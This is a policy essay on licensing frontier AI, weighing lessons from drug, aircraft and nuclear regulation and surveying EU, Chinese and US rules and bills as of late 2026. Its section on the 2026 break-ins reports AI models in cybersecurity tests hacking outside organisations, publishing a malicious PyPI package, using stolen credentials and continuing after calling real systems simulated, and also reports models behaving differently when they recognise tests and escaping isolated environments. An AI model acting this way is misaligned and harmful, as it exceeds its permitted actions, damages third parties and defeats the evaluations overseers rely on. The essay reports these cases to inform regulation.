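Every tablet of a drug the FDA licenses contains the same molecule, so the agency can combine evidence from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that both developers and customers can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it do more. An accident with one version may therefore reveal little about another, and the law has to define how large a change makes a new product.

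When an aircraft design changes, regulators can amend its certificate and reassess only what the change affects. This approach would only partly work for frontier AI. Engineers can usually trace how a new engine affects the rest of an aircraft, although Boeing did this badly with the 737 MAX. Nobody can yet trace the effects of further training through a model in that way, so the developer would have to repeat many of the tests.

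The law could instead license an activity. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for certain later modifications, or for operating the data centre that holds the model. Reactor builders likewise need permission before they build. Licensing an activity avoids having to define the finished model, but it requires a trigger that separates the few dangerous training runs from the many harmless ones.

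Most proposals use computing power to decide what needs a licence. Belfield explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, while a company knows beforehand roughly how much computing power it will use. By 2024, the usual threshold had become 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Belfield assumes that more computing power will keep driving progress, and warns that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

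Algorithms did improve. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the progress of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A licensing law with the usual trigger of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered those models.

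The threshold might still have covered the largest models. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, one commenter notes that "most" is consistent with the biggest Claude models having exceeded the threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and better methods cut that by two-thirds, the next developer can match the model with 10²⁶.

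Lowering the trigger could also burden smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at around 10²⁷. If many of them are below 10²⁶, the gap in computing power between small developers' models and dangerous ones is narrower than Sacks supposed, and any threshold based on computing power will misclassify some companies.

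OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Kaplan's figures, as Faisal reports them, imply that a limit based only on how low the loss fell could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137.

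Kaplan would add a capability score, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but a company cannot measure a model's capability before training it. A law could instead require a company to get permission for its next large training run once one of its existing models passed a set score. A newcomer could still train one dangerous model unnoticed, which is a reason to keep a computing threshold as a second trigger.

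### How safe is safe enough?

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In the milder kind, people can list what might go wrong but cannot assign probabilities, while in the deeper kind they cannot complete the list. The worst harm on record is an especially poor guide to the worst that could happen when a technology has a short record, though people are tempted to treat the two as the same.

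A licensing authority could not copy the FAA's limit of one in a billion, because British regulators derived it from a count of real crashes. A draft bill from Anthropic would block models that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Specifying an amount of harm is not enough either, because the authority also needs to know how likely that harm has to be before it refuses a license.

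Early nuclear regulators assumed that certain accidents would happen and required layered defences against them, and that approach is more useful here. An AI authority could assume that a novice wants to build a biological weapon, that a foreign spy tries to steal the model, and that the model tries to get around its monitors. The developer would have to show that at least two independent defences hold in every case, which wouldn't require anyone to agree on the overall probability of catastrophe.

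The obvious weakness is that the list may leave out an accident, or include a tsunami but underestimate its height. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of refusing approval whenever somebody can imagine a way for a model to end the world. People can imagine one for almost any capable model, so the authority would approve almost none.

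### The break-ins of 2026

Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training could encourage models to behave well in tests and differently in use. In 2026, several models did serious harm during tests, and their developers' earlier evaluations had not predicted it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. Each test required a model to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks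 in the released versions.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the record, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

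Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed this. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A licensing authority that relied on the same audits would presumably have missed the problem too.

Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Both newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. On a real network they might have stopped, or they might have called it simulated and continued, as Mythos 5 did. An authority deciding whether to license Mythos 5.1 would therefore have no reliable way to interpret its alarming rate of harmful actions.

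Even a good test can become much less reliable if dangerous models recognise it. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models while passing all the safe ones. About 1.1% of the models that pass would be dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, that share rises to about 5.8%. Running the same test again would not help much, since the same models would recognise it again.

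Testers can also stop too early. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that standard evaluations limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes what the agent appears able to do. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A regulator would learn little from a one-hour evaluation about what a model does on the second day of a run.

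The developer may also misinterpret an incident. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning suggested that they thought the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased and the behaviour reckless. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself. But it had first put the failure in too mild a category, as Boeing did with MCAS. An authority that accepted the July account would have worried mainly about cables and settings.

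### Where to put the approval gate

The break-ins are a good argument for requiring approval before testing, as regulators do for drug trials. All four happened in evaluations that Anthropic runs before release, so a licence required only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

If approval were required before testing, inspectors would also have easier questions to answer, such as whether the test environment is cut off from the internet and whether somebody is watching who can stop the run. They could answer these without understanding how the model thinks, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if its environments had been isolated as intended. The authority could approve the facility and the procedure, then inspect them without notice. It would not need to approve every run, which would be unworkable given that Anthropic's first search covered about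 141,000 transcripts.

Government testers would need to meet the same requirements. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Isolation can also fail, as it did when several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, which the company disclosed in July. The authority would also need good records, since Anthropic did not discover the earliest of its four incidents, from January, until August.

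Companies also use their models heavily before releasing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Faisal, Anthropic has deployed the most capable system on Kaplan's chart internally but has not released it. Such a model might sabotage the research it is doing, or help build a more dangerous successor, even if no customer ever uses it.

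Carpenter and Ezell observe that a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it, whereas an abandoned drug compound can sit on a shelf for years without hurting anyone. They therefore ask whether some AI development should need approval even if the company does not plan to release the result.

Requiring approval before internal use would be harder to enforce than requiring it before release, because a launch is public and only the company's staff know when internal use begins. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a frontier-advancing model for AI research. If a law required such a pause, inspectors could use it to check the model's security and monitoring, but they would need access to the company's computer records to confirm that the pause had happened.

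### Could an authority judge the evidence?

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has already tried to assess from the inside how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

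Anthropic had the right to redact the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This seriously limits public scrutiny, but it doesn't rule out licensing, because METR's researchers had seen the material. Congress could give a licensing authority the same access and let it keep commercial secrets confidential, as the FDA does. The ambiguity of the evidence is a bigger difficulty. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

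Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that they would be there at the company's invitation. An inspector with legal powers could stay even if the company wanted them to leave.

The authority would need many such people. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, but hiring even a few hundred people who understand it would mean competing with those companies for staff. The authority would also have to keep checking after approval, which drug regulators have not always managed. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

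The authority would also have to decide quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold during a ten-month drug review and 32-fold during the 18 months the NRC now has to review a reactor. The authority would therefore have to decide within weeks and rely on inspectors who had followed the model since training began.

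American administrative law is too slow for that pace. Mark and Scher think approval rules for AI could survive in court, but they see slow rulemaking as the largest obstacle. Congress would first have to pass a law giving an agency the power to require approval, because courts will not let agencies make such a major decision under an old, general statute. The law would also have to specify what a developer is entitled to, and from what point, so that the developer could contest a refusal fairly.

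Free speech protections would probably not rule out licensing frontier AI, though courts are hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone can hear it. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software, and a federal court agreed that the software was speech. Later rulings left the question unsettled. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even if it did protect a model, they think courts would probably allow a licensing procedure with proper safeguards.

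Restricting research would be much harder to defend. To stop researchers from publishing a new training method, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This has mattered more since Kaplan's disclosure. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, those methods would circulate freely, and developers would no longer need the large training runs that the government licensed.

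### Open weights and foreign developers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it privately, outside any monitoring that a licence requires. Drug regulators rely on doctors and pharmacists to control how drugs are used after approval. Carpenter and Ezell see no similar institutions yet for the people who deploy AI models, and think they would be especially hard to establish where the weights are public.

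An authority would therefore have to assess an open model as if somebody had already removed its safeguards. That standard would be strict but fair, because a good refusal rate offers no protection if users can train it away. Safety researchers who could no longer use open models as a result could get supervised access instead.

A national authority also has no power over foreign developers. If the best models available for download from abroad were nine months behind the best American ones, a US refusal to let a company release a model might delay people who want its dangerous capabilities by only nine months. That delay could still be valuable if vaccine makers or software companies used it to prepare. The licence would also still govern how the leading developers use a model internally before a comparable foreign one exists.

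Belfield proposes using access to chips to extend the rules abroad. An international agency would certify each country's licensing regime, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. Within a country, auditors could send random chips a cryptographic challenge, and a late answer might mean that the chip was being used for an undeclared training run. These measures work better the more chips a dangerous model needs. Many frontier models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which weakens the proposal.

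Countries do not always compete by loosening their rules. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe used to regulate drugs more lightly than the United States, then moved towards the stricter American approach. But a country that approved a bad drug mostly harmed its own patients, so it had a strong reason to regulate drugs strictly. A country has less reason to regulate an AI model strictly if the model's harms fall mainly on foreigners.

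### What an AI licence could borrow

Some parts of the older regimes would fit frontier AI much better than others.

| Regime | Worth borrowing | Would not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Separate permission to build and to operate; resident inspectors; layers of defence against assumed accidents | Risk estimates built from recorded failures of pumps and generators |
| Aircraft | Agreement on the tests before the company runs them; review of later changes | A failure limit derived from crash records; letting the maker classify its own worst hazards |
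| Drugs | Permission before the first dangerous test; the maker's duty to supply the proof; raw data for the regulator | Trials on a large sample of people who resemble later users |
| Offshore safety cases | A duty to explain why the chosen precautions are enough | Comparison with long-established good practice |

The parts of licensing that carry over to frontier AI are mostly powers and procedures, and the missing parts are mostly ways of measuring risk. This gives opponents of licensing a strong argument. If an authority cannot tell which models are dangerous, requiring its approval causes delay and gives hospitals, banks and governments false confidence in the models it approves. The authority may also be slow to admit that it was wrong to approve a model. Developers below the threshold or outside the country can continue without approval.

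Supporters of licensing can reply that good tests have often come after regulators gained the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that an agency's ability to write rules for testing depends heavily on its role as gatekeeper, because companies run the tests properly when they need the results to get approval. The FDA gained control over new drugs in 1938, when clinical trials were still primitive by later standards, and its requirements developed together with the science. If a government waits for reliable AI tests before creating a licence, those tests might take much longer to develop.

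Carpenter and Ezell favour starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learning from them. That would be sensible for a technology whose mistakes people could survive and study. They acknowledge that this approach may not work for the most severe risks, because a catastrophe could happen while regulators were still learning.

The objection that tests are poor is strongest at release, when an authority has to predict how a model will behave among millions of users. It is much weaker against requiring approval before hazardous testing or internal use, because an inspector then mainly checks whether the model is currently contained and monitored and whether its weights are secure. A government could license those activities now without claiming to know that any model is safe. At release, it could at least refuse models whose safeguards testers quickly defeat,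 though a model that passed might still be dangerous in ways nobody had thought to test.

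## Which kind of rule frontier AI developers now face

As of December 2026, a company in the United States or the European Union can release a frontier model without first getting permission. Both have binding rules for the largest developers, but these mostly require a company to assess its own risks and report on them, as human-rights due diligence (HRDD) does. China requires approval before a chatbot reaches the public, mainly to control what it says.

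### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that used fewer, because of its capabilities. A developer therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the extra duties by training a model more efficiently, as it could if the threshold were the only test.

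The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

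The EU AI Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that supplies some of the detail. A company that signs the code must write a safety framework, define levels of risk and decide in advance which it would accept. It promises not to release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

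The report contains some of the information the FDA would see in a drug application, but the developer does not have to wait for approval. The developer also sets its own level of acceptable risk, which a drug company cannot do.

The Act gave the Commission its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power to stop a developer is stronger than anything in most HRDD laws. But the Commission will usually use this power after release, once it has found a problem, and a recall cannot reach copies of an open model already downloaded.

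### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Its training threshold is ten times the European one. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53's duties for individual frontier models may not apply to them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that governments disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

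California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The state can therefore enforce a developer's commitments, but the developer decides what to commit to, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

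The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The Claude models that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 apparently injured nobody, so the break-ins would not have fallen into that category.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk first and would not have needed approval to release a model, but judges could have enforced the ban. The final version dropped it. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

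### China's approval for public chatbots

Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This requirement is legally a filing but in practice a licence, because officials test the model and can withhold the registration it needs to launch.

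The tests mostly concern content. Technical requirements issued in 2024 list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company must show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable and that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

That standard may suit censorship, which can tolerate an occasional forbidden answer, but it would be far too weak to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The rule also exempts models that are not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

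China has nevertheless shown that officials can examine a large number of models before launch without stopping an AI industry. Their task was fairly easy, because an official can tell whether an answer breaks the rules by reading it. A biosecurity inspector would have the harder task of judging whether an answer would help an attacker.

### The American order of 2 June

No US federal law requires frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risk. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities.

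Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model before the public launch and can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

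An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a compulsory licence or preclearance. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* points out that the government gets no veto and the developer still chooses its launch date.

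Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warned that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become expected practice, and that a company that stays out may come under informal pressure. Soon afterwards, a company that had taken part came under formal pressure.

### How Claude Fable was withdrawn and came back

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. According to the Cato Institute, the White House then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable and the related Mythos models, even if they lived in the United States. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export wherever that person is. Cato says Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone.

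Another private company had reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Cato adds that Anthropic thought it had the government's assurance that the model was safe, because officials had helped to test it. The government gave verbal evidence to justify the controls, but no expert report. It lifted the controls after weeks of private talks. Fable returned with safeguards that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed a new model, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

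Cato concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in disguise, with no public standard and no way to appeal. The complaint about standards is persuasive. A developer that asks whether its model is a covered frontier model learns only whether the government would like early access, not which safeguards would make the model safe enough to sell. It may be sensible to keep the NSA's tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass, but it is much harder to defend keeping the required level of safety secret.

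Cato slightly overstates its case on appeals, because a company can bring a constitutional claim. Anthropic has gone to court over another measure, the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Still, Congress exempted the main export control statute from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge federal agencies in court, and even a successful constitutional case would probably have taken longer than the shutdown lasted.

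Calling the system a licence is less accurate. A licence would have required Anthropic to wait for permission, but Anthropic launched Fable and the government intervened afterwards. That is closer to an unannounced power of recall. The difference would shrink if developers started clearing every launch with the White House to avoid a similar intervention, as drug companies plan their trials around what the FDA will accept. OpenAI's delay may be an early sign of this, but two cases are limited evidence.

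Anthropic had cooperated with the voluntary tests, so the Fable episode does not support Cato's further inference that companies refusing them will face retaliation. The episode suggests that passing the tests gives a developer no protection, which is more troubling for developers. The FDA, by contrast, must follow a legal procedure to withdraw a drug company's approval.

### The accord of 29 September

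The break-ins by AI models increased the pressure on the government. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an agreement at the White House. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems were working as intended, and to try to stop their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies would develop robust internal controls.

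The accord that Trump and major AI executives signed is voluntary and described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). A company that breaks the agreement faces no penalty under it, though a regulator could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

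The accord has the form of human rights due diligence (HRDD) with an auditor added, which makes it stronger than the UN's Guiding Principles, under which a company judges itself. But the auditor would reportedly check whether a system does what its designers intended, and a model could do that and still be dangerous. For example, a model designed to be excellent at biology may also help an attacker. The auditor would also need the power to publish its findings or report them to the government, because otherwise only the auditor and the company would know that the company had failed.

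### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills in the U.S. Congress would go further. The most detailed is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

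Larger developers have more duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it by the time of release and tell the government about critical safety incidents, which include loss of control even if nobody is hurt. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a safety framework and an annual audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must retain an independent verification organisation, which assesses its safety work continuously and can see unredacted records.

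The only licences in the bill are for these verifiers. The Commerce Department would issue them, check that the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, and revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. This is better than letting a company choose any certifier it likes. But the verifier is still a private organisation that the developer hires. The bill also protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it engaged in wilful misconduct, so fear of losing its licence would have to keep it strict.

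Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is essentially the cost-benefit test for refusing a licence, except that the definition appears to count all of the model's benefits, including those available from a rival model. A verifier could therefore accept a higher chance of disaster than a regulator who counted only the benefits society would lose if the licence were refused.

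A verifier that found too much risk could not block the release. If it found an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The order would normally work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless there is no time.
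2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue, the Secretary needs a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

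This would answer much of Cato's complaint. The bill would make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have sued over export controls that the government imposed for that reason. The government might still have imposed them by giving a different reason, such as keeping useful technology away from foreign rivals.

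The protection also has a gap, because no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales without any court deciding whether the order was lawful. Fable's withdrawal lasted only weeks, so an official could impose a similar one under the bill, though the developer would be entitled to see the evidence.

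The bill also leaves unclear how close a disaster must be before the Secretary can act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, a model that might help with an attack in five years presents an imminent catastrophic risk today. But a court might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, which would stop the Secretary from acting until much later.

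Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though they are more likely to need to lower it as training becomes more efficient. As written, the reporting duties and emergency orders would not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The most disputed part of the bill is preemption, which would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but the July text has no end date. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June draft because it would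 turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace the state laws with stronger duties, since none of them has a comparable emergency order. It would also stop states from adding an approval requirement for catastrophic risk if Congress had done too little.

### Bills that would let the government block a release

Senate leaders have discussed giving the government a broader power, to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises Reuters' reporting on the talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Companies could challenge a block in court. Developers would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September the senators had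 published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

The reports leave open whether the Senate draft would create a licence. If a developer must wait while officials examine its model, the draft contains an approval gate. If the developer may launch unless officials object in time, their delay amounts to permission, as it did under the American drug law of 1938. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this flaw in another proposal, which would require testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could launch it if the centre missed its deadline. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there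 are only about five frontier developers.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also require testing before a powerful model reaches the market, but at the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

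The strictest proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

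Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Current models already match skilled people on many programming and mathematical tasks. Depending on how officials interpreted "broad", the new department might have to order the destruction of models that companies already sell, which would leave it few advanced systems to license.

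Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan plan, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). California had published recommendations for state-set baseline safety standards the day before. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the newest state and federal proposals assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe, without settling what evidence should trigger a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure.

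*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies supply those triggers within six months by publishing hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, much as American authorities already classify nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Examiners would work inside the companies. But nobody can identify what a model can do as reliably as a biologist can identify the virus in a laboratory.

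None of these federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Where the gates are

| Rule | Who judges first? | Can an authority stop the model? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer | Yes, usually after release | Due diligence with a power of recall |
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | The developer | No | Due diligence |
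| China's filing rule | The regulator | Yes, before public launch | Approval gate, mainly for content |
| US order of June and accord of September | The developer | No | Voluntary due diligence |
| US export controls, as used on Fable | The White House | Yes, without a published safety standard | Improvised recall |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, then a private verifier for the largest | Yes, if the risk is imminent | Due diligence with an emergency brake |
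| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland Security | Yes, in certain emergencies | Emergency brake |
| Senate draft (proposed) | Undecided | Yes, before release | Possibly an approval gate |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (proposed) | A new federal department | Yes, before deployment | Approval gate and a ban |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe to stop a model, so a developer whose tests were inconclusive could carry on. If the law required prior approval instead, that developer would have to wait.

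No rule now in force in the United States, the EU or China requires a developer to get permission before testing a dangerous model or using it internally. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover both activities, but only after someone had noticed the danger and told the Secretary.

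## Whether voluntary diligence delays binding regulation or prepares it

California and the EU require the largest frontier developers to write a safety framework, test models against it and report the results, which is roughly what several of them had already promised to do. People who want stricter rules disagree about whether those promises helped. Some fear forestalling, in which voluntary action by firms weakens or postpones binding regulation. Others think voluntary diligence prepares for binding regulation, because legislators can make a working practice compulsory more easily than they can invent one.

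### How voluntary action can hold off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model forestalling as a contest between an industry and the people it harms. In outline, the contest has three steps:

1. The companies decide how much of the harm to prevent voluntarily.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law, which costs time and money.
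3. If the public campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard.

The companies can predict how the public will respond, so they do just enough at the first step to make a campaign not worth the effort.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pollution from some chemical plants costs the neighbours $100 million a year. A law would cut that by $60 million, but winning and defending it would cost the neighbours $25 million a year. If the companies do nothing, the neighbours campaign for the law, because they would gain $35 million a year after those costs. If the companies voluntarily cut the harm by $35 million, the law would add only another $25 million of benefit, which is no more than the campaign costs. The neighbours then don't campaign, and the companies avoid cutting the last $25 million of harm, which is probably the most expensive part to cut.

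To head off a campaign for a law, companies have to make voluntary cuts worth the law's benefit to the public minus the cost of campaigning. If the law is worth $60 million and campaigning costs $50 million, cuts worth $10 million are enough. If campaigning costs more than $60 million, the companies need not do anything. Voluntary action is therefore largest where the public could most easily get a law. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemical releases, which companies reduced when membership of conservation groups rose. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, though it might also reflect customers and employees who wanted cleaner factories.

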